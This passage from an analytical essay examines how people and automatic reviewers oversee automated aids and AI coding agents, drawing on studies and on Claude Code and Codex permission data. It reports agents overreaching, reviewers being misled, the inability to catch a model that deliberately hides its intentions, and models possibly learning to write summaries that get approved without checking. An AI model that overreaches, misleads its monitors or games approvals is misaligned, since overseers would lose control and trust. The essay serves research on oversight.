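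People may also be reluctant to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

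The group with advance rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unwanted actions. The group that judged every action blocked 60%, and the group with the AI reviewer blocked 54%. People in the advance-rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything.

Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan did not test this. The groups were not fully random, because Yan assigned everyone recruited later to the group with rules. Nobody in the study was in a hurry. The large share of "ask" rules matters most during surges, because each one postpones a decision until the person is busiest.

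Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users set them up for convenience, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and a permission granted to stop an interruption remains in force afterwards.

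So people who decide calmly in advance may leave too much undecided, while people who decide in the middle of their work may hand over too much. The groups and their tools differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. An organisation could combine the approaches, as CODA does, by fixing the list of tasks that may move and using the measured load only to determine when they move. Someone would still have to choose "allow" or "never" for each task on the list.

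### Showing the situation or giving the order

Which stage of the decision moves to the machine also matters. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the wings or the tail. The two kinds of icing need different responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that also told them what to do.

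According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), both displays led to more correct responses when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. The loss was greater with the command display.

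A command display is still better if it is accurate often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the aid is right, pilots respond correctly 95% of the time to a command and 90% of the time to a status display. When it is wrong, they respond correctly 30% and 50% of the time. With accuracy A, the command display is better when:

A × (0.95 − 0.90) > (1 − A) × (0.50 − 0.30)

This is true if A is above 80%. If hurried pilots need longer to work out a response from the status display, and choose correctly only 80% of the time even when the display is accurate, the command display is better when A is above about 57%. Deadline pressure therefore favours commands such as "Climb, climb", as long as it does not also make the aid less accurate.

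Manzey and colleagues made a similar comparison with 56 engineering students running the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, and the size of these benefits depended on how much the aid did. Students who had used the third aid had trouble when it failed and they had to work by hand. Unlike the pilots' losses, the students' tendency to trust a wrong diagnosis did not depend on which aid they had. In two earlier experiments with this kind of simulation, 21% and 75% of participants had followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without checking it properly.

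Two of these three researchers and two American colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in 2014. For each experiment, they ranked the versions tested by how much the automation did and correlated this ranking with how well people performed. The correlation is +1 if performance improves with every step towards more automation and −1 if it worsens with every step.

| | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
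|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tends to improve performance in routine operation and worsen it when the automation fails. These figures show how consistently performance changed, but not by how much, and differences that were not statistically significant count as ties.

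The tradeoff seemed steepest where the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Among experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown. This pattern is the best-known reason for letting aids inform people but not choose for them. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it averages only two experiments, both by the Berlin group that ran the life-support study.

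The line may still be a sensible place for caution, since the icing experiment supports the same conclusion. But it does not settle who should decide in a surge. A triage nurse who sees only a well-organised summary must still choose an urgency level for every patient, and she lacks the time to do that.

### Where to spend the checks

An organisation can also keep the aid's authority fixed and change which cases people check. Suppose reviewers can properly check 200 of 1,000 cases, and the aid has made 100 errors. A random 200 cases would include about 20 of the errors. If a risk score places 60 errors in the riskiest 200 cases, reviewers who check those cases will look at three times as many errors in the same time. The number of cases sent for review has to match the reviewers' capacity, as it does in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, where the threshold for a check rises with the queue. With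 a fixed threshold, three times as many cases would mean three times as many checks, and the reviewers would hurry through all of them.

This sorting may also help the reviewers notice errors. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. In the invented example, 10% of all the cases contain an error, compared with 30% of those the reviewers see.

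The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Compared with having two radiologists read every scan, this approach required 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the routing may not account for all of the improvement. The trial took place during ordinary screening, with no sudden change in cases.

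Making each output quicker to check has a similar effect to adding reviewers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Mazes suit this method unusually well because anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it reaches the exit. A display can't make a recommendation this easy to check if it depends on facts missing from the screen, such as how ill the patient looks.

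People can check reversible actions afterwards, and checking a sample may be enough. A random sample finds common faults far more reliably than rare ones. If the aid makes the same mistake in 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 cases has an 87% chance of including it at least once. If the mistake occurs in one case in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Some of the sample should come from cases with risk scores in the safe range, because nobody would otherwise see the errors in them.

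Reserve reviewers can greatly shorten queues. Under the same assumptions as before, patients wait 76 minutes on average when one triage nurse is busy 95% of the time. With a second, equally fast nurse, they wait about one minute. In a surge of 20 patients an hour, five are waiting after the first hour. If the second nurse starts then, the two of them clear the backlog in half an hour, even though patients keep arriving. These figures cover only delay. A reserve nurse who rarely does triage may work quickly but make mistakes, so the hospital would have to give her regular practice.

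### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents are a large-scale test of these ideas. They write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Some of those commands can delete files or send private data elsewhere, so their makers had them stop and ask permission before many actions.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. Such a high rate does not prove that people have stopped checking, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9%. The response to plans is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they engage with a proposal when it concerns the direction of the work. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe.

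To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in one permission prompt per session, replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People caught only 6 commands that the automatic check missed, so they added almost nothing to it. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with code they depend on. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even with these limitations, a tester who approves an obviously destructive command has not usefully checked it.

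*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this happens, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Practitioners paid less attention as requests became familiar, and how closely they checked depended on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. About 52% said they check after the agent has finished. This may be a sensible use of their time, since a developer can judge a finished change as a whole but may not know what a single command is for.

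Developers of these agents have replaced many of the prompts. Claude Code's "auto mode" became the default for several kinds of subscription in August 2026. It lets the agent edit project files freely, because the user can review and undo those edits later. A separate AI model checks riskier commands and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a similar way. It can act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and another AI agent reviews requests to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

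| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have given users 720 prompts instead of 3. The two companies have in effect built the kind of routing that the Swedish trial used, with far fewer cases left for people.

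The automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the missed cases, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour, but testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues add that it cannot protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

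### Whether the design wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person cannot be a dependable safeguard if the design of agents steadily weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more plans, commands and text than anyone can follow, so users start to approve by habit. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skill to judge it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

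The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits the first step, though only some sessions lasted that long and different testers may explain part of the drop. The argument about lost skill rests on research into other kinds of automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' own reports. The training loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a risk whenever approval differs from careful checking.

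Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend resemble what the companies have done. They suggest saving people's attention for decisions that need judgment, letting machines check the rest, and grouping related changes for a person to review together. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic did this and found that its testers did not. Other proposals include breaks, rotating people between tasks, sharing oversight across shifts, and regular practice without AI. Their paper draws these ideas from earlier research and does not test them as a package.

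Auto mode reduces the tedious approvals they complained about but may worsen the loss of skill and awareness. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes, and promotes it for tasks that run unattended for hours. A developer who no longer approves commands may have more attention for reviewing the finished work, but has more of it to review and has seen less of how it was produced.

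The remaining interruptions are also the hardest to handle. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automatic reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user, who may not have looked at the screen for two hours, then has to judge an agent that keeps trying actions the reviewer flags as dangerous. Air traffic controllers face a similar problem, but pausing the agent does little harm in most programming, so the user can take as long as necessary to find out what it was doing, unless someone has set a pace that makes stopping seem too disruptive.
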